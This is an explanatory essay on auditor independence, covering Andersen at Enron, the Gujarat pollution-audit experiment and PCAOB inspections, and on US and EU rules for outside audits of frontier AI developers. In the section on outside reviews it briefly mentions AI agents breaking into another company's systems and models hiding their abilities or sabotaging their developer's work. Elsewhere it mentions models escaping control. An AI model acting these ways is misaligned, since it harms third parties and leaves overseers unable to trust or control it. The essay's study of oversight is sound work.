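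### Arthur Andersen's two jobs at Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so its auditors sometimes relied on checks by their own colleagues. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them wrote afterward that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive, but they kept the company as a client. Carl Bass, one of the firm's in-house experts on accounting rules, had objected to how Enron treated some of its partnerships. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

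Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms are the most trustworthy, because a firm caught covering for one client can lose all the others. By that reasoning, Andersen should not have covered for Enron, whose $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen did lose its other clients. But the partner in charge of an audit has different incentives from the firm. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, would have lost most of his work if Enron had left, and Andersen let the partners on an account overrule experts like Bass.

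Andersen may not have been unusual. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey (2004) compared the large clients of the big audit firms and found that Andersen's clients had not restated their accounts noticeably more often than other firms' clients. Selling consulting to audit clients was normal in the industry, so closing one bad firm would not have removed the conflict of interest.

### The Gujarat experiment

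Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

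Few people trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, which suggests that some auditors never took the samples. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not act on them.

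Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try another arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

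- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

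Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings, without warning the auditors, at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The table shows the results for boiler-chimney dust, which the law limits to 150 milligrams per cubic meter.

| Dust readings | According to the auditors | According to the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor: just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
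| Plants that hired their own auditor: over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor: just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors who make up a number apparently pick one that passes without looking too good. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing in a standard figure was easier than documenting an excellent one.

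Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Assigned auditors did so about 80% less often. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at its assigned plants than at the plants that had hired it. Assigning auditors therefore didn't improve reporting just by attracting more honest firms.

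About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of the organic waste in water, a drop that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, where the average was 191 and the limit 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It issued a closure warning or had the plant's power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raise the estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

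Because the researchers changed four things together, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. But the bonus alone can't have made honest auditing more profitable than inventing readings. The researchers estimate that traveling to a plant and taking and testing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An auditor who did the work and finished in the most accurate half cleared 26,500 rupees, while one who invented the readings and finished in the bottom quarter kept 35,000. Auditors must also have cared about losing future assignments or their certificates, or been willing to do the job properly once their pay covered the cost.

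Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer. The main obstacle to copying the system elsewhere is that nobody can cheaply repeat a judgment about whether a company's controls work, whereas a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later. A financial auditor also needs time to learn a client's books, so the researchers suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

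### Private inspectors in factories

Clothing brands and other buyers hire private firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labor, unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and similar problems. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 of these inspections in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

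These are correlations, and a factory that pays for its own inspection may be better run than one whose customer insists on it. Still, the findings on training and repeat visits suggest that changing who pays for inspections would solve only part of the problem.

### Who checks the auditors?

The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, checks US financial audits much as the engineering colleges checked audits in Gujarat. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers for selected audits and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. It must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years, and it publishes a report each time. It can also fine firms and bar them from auditing listed companies. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026)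 expanded one report to include such criticisms after a firm failed to do so.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of the six largest firms' inspected audits that were deficient.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
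| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Smaller audit firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of 39% for 2024 across all the firms it inspected, down from 46% the year before. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with 66% of inspected audits deficient in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

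A deficiency here means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Suppose an auditor tests whether customers will pay their overdue bills by sampling from a list the company supplied, but never checks that the list is complete. The opinion is unsupported, but the accounts may still be accurate. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its reports, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits at these six firms led to a restatement. This offers investors some reassurance, but less than the audit firms imply, because undiscovered errors don't lead to restatements.

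The rates also can't be generalized to all audits. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, which pushes the rates up, but they examine only some areas of each, so they may miss faults elsewhere. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, who used to work at EY, said that firms work out which clients inspectors are likely to pick and send "an army" to those audits (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*). If so, a falling rate may partly reflect firms getting better at guessing which audits will be inspected.

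George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts the 2025 figures for another reason. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that if the recent trend had continued, the four largest firms would have had a combined rate of 14% to 17%. The actual rate was 8%. The odds that chance explains the drop from 2024 are about 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. A firm can object to a draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The PCAOB published the four reports together in August, but it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer thinks such challenges could explain the different dates. The four firms have had a fairly low rate before. Thomson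 Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* notes that their combined rate was 12% in 2020. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its results.

Inspections seem to have made audits better over the longer run. For years some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors reported more material weaknesses and more doubts about clients' survival than auditors in countries that refused. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors criticized a firm's audits of financial controls more often, the firm later issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were in fact wrong.

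The PCAOB keeps its legal powers but has lost much of its independence from the current government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its new plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm, and the board has set up five specialist units for investigations (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). A new standard for audit firms' quality controls takes effect on December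 15, 2026, but in September the PCAOB (2026) voted to drop a requirement for an external check on those controls.

### Independence rules and the evidence for them

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress wrote a separate rule for each of Andersen's conflicts of interest. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but now through the audit committee.

Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing or several other services. They can still sell them tax advice if the audit committee approves. The evidence for this ban is mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulated figures. But William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz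 (2004) found no clear link between restatements and what companies had paid their auditors for computer systems or internal auditing. They also found that companies that bought tax advice from their auditors restated less often.

Rotating auditors has somewhat better support. The lead partner on a US audit must step down after five years. China has a similar rule, and Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) had data on the corrections that auditors there required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner whose successor will soon read the files has reason to correct mistakes, and the successor has no past decisions to defend. However, a study of Taiwanese companies found little improvement. Some reformers want companies to change the whole audit firm. Duflo and colleagues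 note that three former SEC chairmen supported this before Congress in 2002, without success, and the EU now generally requires it after ten years. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and each new firm had the same reason to please its client.

A US audit firm also can't audit a company if someone from the audit team has become its chief executive or finance chief within the past year. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams (2004) found signs of more flattering accounts at companies where a former partner of the audit firm was an officer or director. Marshall Geiger and colleagues (2005) found no such pattern among a wider group of people who moved from auditor to client. The danger may come mainly from senior people, whose former subordinates now have to challenge them.

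Lawsuits give auditors a reason to resist a client. In 1995 Congress limited the damages that auditors usually have to pay in securities cases. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that auditors had since become less likely to warn investors about companies that soon went bankrupt. But liability can also lead auditors to do pointless tests that would look good in court.

The remaining option is to change who pays. Besides Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed most where the first agency seemed to have the most business at stake. Part of such a system already exists for listed companies, because companies and brokers have to pay a fee that funds the PCAOB. England has gone further with its local councils, where a central body chooses most of the auditors and sets their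 fees. But after a long period of low fees, few firms there wanted the work, and by the September 2023 deadline auditors had finished only five of 467 audits for the year.

### Do audits become box-checking?

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organizations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, so audits end up certifying paperwork. For example, in August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under an international labor standard that covers fire safety. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

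The PCAOB's plans raise the same concern. Logothetis wants inspectors to put more weight on each firm's quality control system, comparing this to airline regulators, who check maintenance records and procedures rather than every flight. But US aviation inspectors also inspect individual aircraft. According to a PCAOB presentation, its inspectors would still review selected audits, and how serious the concern is will depend largely on how many they review.

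The Gujarat results are a partial reply to Power. Plants in both groups had the same three visits, forms and legal limits, but the forms contained mostly false information in one group and much better information in the other. The difference came from who hired the auditors and whether anyone repeated their work. That reply holds only where the checklist covers the right things. An honest auditor whose checklist left out locked doors would still have passed the Karachi factory.

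Giving auditors more discretion would help with incomplete lists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers in which auditors could set their own measures rather than having to accept the ones a company prefers. But discretion also gives a friendly auditor more room to be lenient. A false dust reading is easy to expose because the limit is a number, while two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously.

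Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and an overseer modeled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. The government would approve the overseer's standards, which would give them legal weight but also let a later administration weaken them, as the SEC's treatment of the PCAOB since 2025 suggests.

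## What must AI developers disclose now, and who checks it?

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. New York will require much the same from 2027. Neither state requires developers to hire anyone to check what they publish. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from 2028. A bill in Congress would require audits nationally and add a second, stricter check for the very largest developers.

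### Promises and published frameworks

These laws grew out of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and would publish what the models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies signed later. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

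Such a plan is now called a frontier AI framework. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It describes a test for each and lists the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches a threshold. By late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted 12 companies with a framework.

A company can rewrite its framework when it likes. OpenAI's April 2025 version let the company loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to hold models back unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Both companies announced these changes openly, but an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework is using a standard that the developer can relax.

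Companies also publish safety test results for each major model in a report, often called a system card or model card. Some of these reports have been late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and released its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August.

### How good are the disclosures?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched their promises. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The scores cover only public information, so some of the companies that scored zero may protect their weights well without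 disclosing it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others have published since 2023, scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses about building, testing and distributing its main model. In the third edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens once people use the models. The average fell partly because the questions became harder and the index added companies that disclose little, but established developers also became less open. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing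 from a high one.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true. A developer would earn the same point for publishing an invented figure for its training data as for publishing the real one.

Listed companies of every kind also write about AI in their annual reports to the SEC, mostly as users of the technology. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied more than 30,000 of these reports and found that the share mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many passages were generic or left out what the company was doing about the risk. Because the SEC's rules concern risks to a company's shareholders, these passages may inform investors in an insurer that uses a chatbot, but they are of little use to someone worried about whether a new model could help make a weapon.

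### Outside reviews by invitation

Some developers let outsiders examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's AI testing institute in August 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research do similar testing. METR also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

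For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR test the model, see its reasoning and ask how it had been trained. The questions about training mattered because some kinds of training could have taught the model to hide its abilities. METR had to take most of the answers on trust, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's own model would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

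These reviews are closer to a second opinion than to an audit. The developer decides whether to have one, what the reviewers see, and, in OpenAI's case, whether they may publish. The reviewers have no common criteria. But they examine whether a model is dangerous, which a compliance audit may never do.

### California, New York and the EU

The state laws follow a common regulatory model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. The version New York's legislature first passed covered models that cost more than $100 million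 in computing, but lawmakers have since amended it to match California's definitions.

These laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must also report on the catastrophic risks of each new model and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Developers attest to the rest themselves and face fines for false statements.

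The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

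The code is the only one of these regimes that calls for outside evaluators to test the models themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives developers less reason to help train more. Developers send the full framework and model report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

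| | In force | Deadline to report a serious incident | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

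The state figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

### The audits that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both considered the audits that advocates had pushed for, but neither state's final law includes them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

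| Bill | Audit clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Annual compliance audit from 2026 | The governor vetoed the bill |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced (2025) | Annual compliance audit | Lawmakers removed the clause before passing the bill |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | Annual compliance audit from 2030 | Lawmakers removed the clause in September 2025, before passing the bill |
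| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Enacted |

Legislators don't have to explain amendments, so the reasons are partly guesswork. We can infer little from the veto of SB 1047, because Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of their use. Expert advice wasn't the obstacle in 2025, since the group Newsom appointed after the veto spoke well of outside assessment in its final report, and SB 53 drew heavily on that report.

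The most likely reasons for dropping the audit clause from SB 53 are opposition from developers and a shortage of auditors. Technology companies had fought SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and a narrower bill was easier for him to sign. The clause's 2030 start date suggests that its drafters doubted there would be enough auditors sooner. But they could have kept the clause with its long delay, and Illinois later accepted a much shorter one, so concern about a shortage of auditors is a weaker explanation than politics.

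### What Illinois will require

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift away from relying on developers' own documents.

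The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time would fall outside the definition.

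A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, report on new models, and send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who takes the wording seriously would therefore have to check whether the company's public claims about safety were true.

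The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, which the audit does not cover. The auditor should look at the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but need not check that the company reported every incident, which is the check an investor or a neighbor would most want. Another clause, on federal law, seems to assume that the audit covers incident reporting, so the drafters may have meant it to. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury.

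The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the act doesn't define the phrase. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release. In 2028 it releases five models, testing four beforehand and the fifth two weeks after release, and finds nothing alarming. One auditor might report substantial compliance with one material deviation. Another might conclude that the developer failed to comply, because the promise was meant to prevent the release of untested models. Auditors of financial controls had similar difficulty with "material weakness", and the PCAOB needed two standards to settle what the term meant in practice.

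For each material deviation, the report must explain what happened and why, and recommend improvements. This will be awkward for the company, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation that carries a fine. Managers objected to the SEC's 1979 proposal on financial controls for a similar reason. The easiest way for an AI developer to avoid this problem is to write a vague framework, since a promise to test models "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

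Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have access to experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and can replace it the next year. The Illinois act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or clearly stop it from selling the developer other services. It has no cooling-off period for people who move between the auditor and the developer. No public body licenses the auditors or inspects their work, as the PCAOB does for financial audits. These rules look weak, since auditors in Gujarat falsified readings even under a three-year limit on their service.

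The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The act grants access only to materials, so the auditor has no express right to interview staff or run the models. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable when a leaked file could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but they also mean that an auditor might leave without working papers. Nobody could then check later whether enough evidence supported the conclusion.

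The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them real authority. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for a chief safety officer or equivalent, board oversight, and written procedures for escalating incidents. This part of the audit most resembles a Section 404(b) audit, which accounting firms already know how to do.

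The report must also list the audit staff, the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer does the redacting itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, and even if they ask for more, the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". They might obtain the full report in a lawsuit. The drafters evidently foresaw that it could reach the state, because they exempted it from public records requests.

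Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These caps equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and they are trivial for the leading developers. An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act.

The developer must hire its first auditor for 2028, but the act sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late that year or 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers try a practice audit first. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors, because accountants tend to lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

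### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, would require an audit much like the Illinois one and a separate check on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

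| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Did it substantially comply with its own framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
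| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | A competent third party | A competent third party | An organization licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

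The federal bill's audit threshold depends on spending as well as revenue, so it would cover a different set of companies than Illinois's. A startup that has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. An established company with $600 million in revenue last year that has spent $900 million on AI over three years would need one only in Illinois. Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to which companies can build dangerous models.

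The federal bill is stricter than the Illinois law in a few other ways. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies couldn't choose standards they were sure to meet. Developers would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one was hurt. A developer that skipped its audit for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

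It is unclear whether the Under Secretary would get the full audit report. One clause would give the Under Secretary and the attorney general only a redacted copy, but another would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

The adequacy assessment has no equivalent in state law. Only an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, could perform it. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back at least to a 2019 paper on "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield.

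The bill would have the IVO judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 500, since $10 trillion divided by 500 is $20 billion. Two IVOs that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 would therefore disagree about whether the same safeguards were adequate. If the anticipated benefits doubled, the limit would double too, to 1 in 250. The test lets benefits to the developer's customers offset a danger to everyone else, as cost-benefit tests usually do.

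The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether those steps are enough. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days.

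An IVO's finding that safeguards fall short would not in itself lead to a fine. The bill penalizes developers only if they refuse access, fail to hire an IVO or misrepresent their response. Without an emergency order, the pressure on a developer would come from having to publish a redacted copy of each report.

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, probably no firm or insurer would accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt it. But auditors gave fewer warnings of impending bankruptcies after Congress limited their liability in 1995. The bill relies on licensing instead of lawsuits. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards,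 unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. An official appointed by the secretary of commerce would enforce this rule, and the SEC's treatment of the PCAOB since 2025 shows how much oversight can change with an administration.

The sponsors seem to have considered the Pentagon's shortage of assessors. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, rather than on a fixed date. However, licensing a single IVO would set the deadline for all of them. GAO would have to report to Congress each year on how many IVOs have licenses, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out, and whether they are independent of the industry.

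### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

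The clause overriding the state laws would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would get a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the state laws would stop applying that day, and the federal audit duty would begin on March 1, 2028, two months later than the Illinois one. During that year, developers would have to report on new models but not publish a framework. Illinois instead lets its emergency management agency designate a federal law as equivalent, including its audit requirements. Developers that follow the federal law then count as complying with the state's.

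Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ban on enforcing them, after AI safety groups and many state officials campaigned against it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His June 2026 order on frontier AI set up only a voluntary government review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins. The FRONTIER Act offers defenders of state laws more than the 2025 ban did, because it would replace the state rules with stricter ones.

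LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House energy committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). HB9925 had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

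### Who wants outside checks?

State and federal supporters of these laws give different reasons for acting. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he told the Daily Herald and other outlets that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from the lack of regulation. Obernolte wants one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

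Leading developers have also asked for regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and rules for the industry. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favorably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Such a law would go further than the Illinois audit, which lets the auditor in once a year to look at documents.

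Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry gets its regulator to serve it, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge has some force against a power to block training, which could protect whichever company is ahead at the time, but it is much weaker against audits. The federal bill would require audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the adequacy assessments only of those that have spent $10 billion, so the heaviest costs would fall on Anthropic, OpenAI and their largest competitors.

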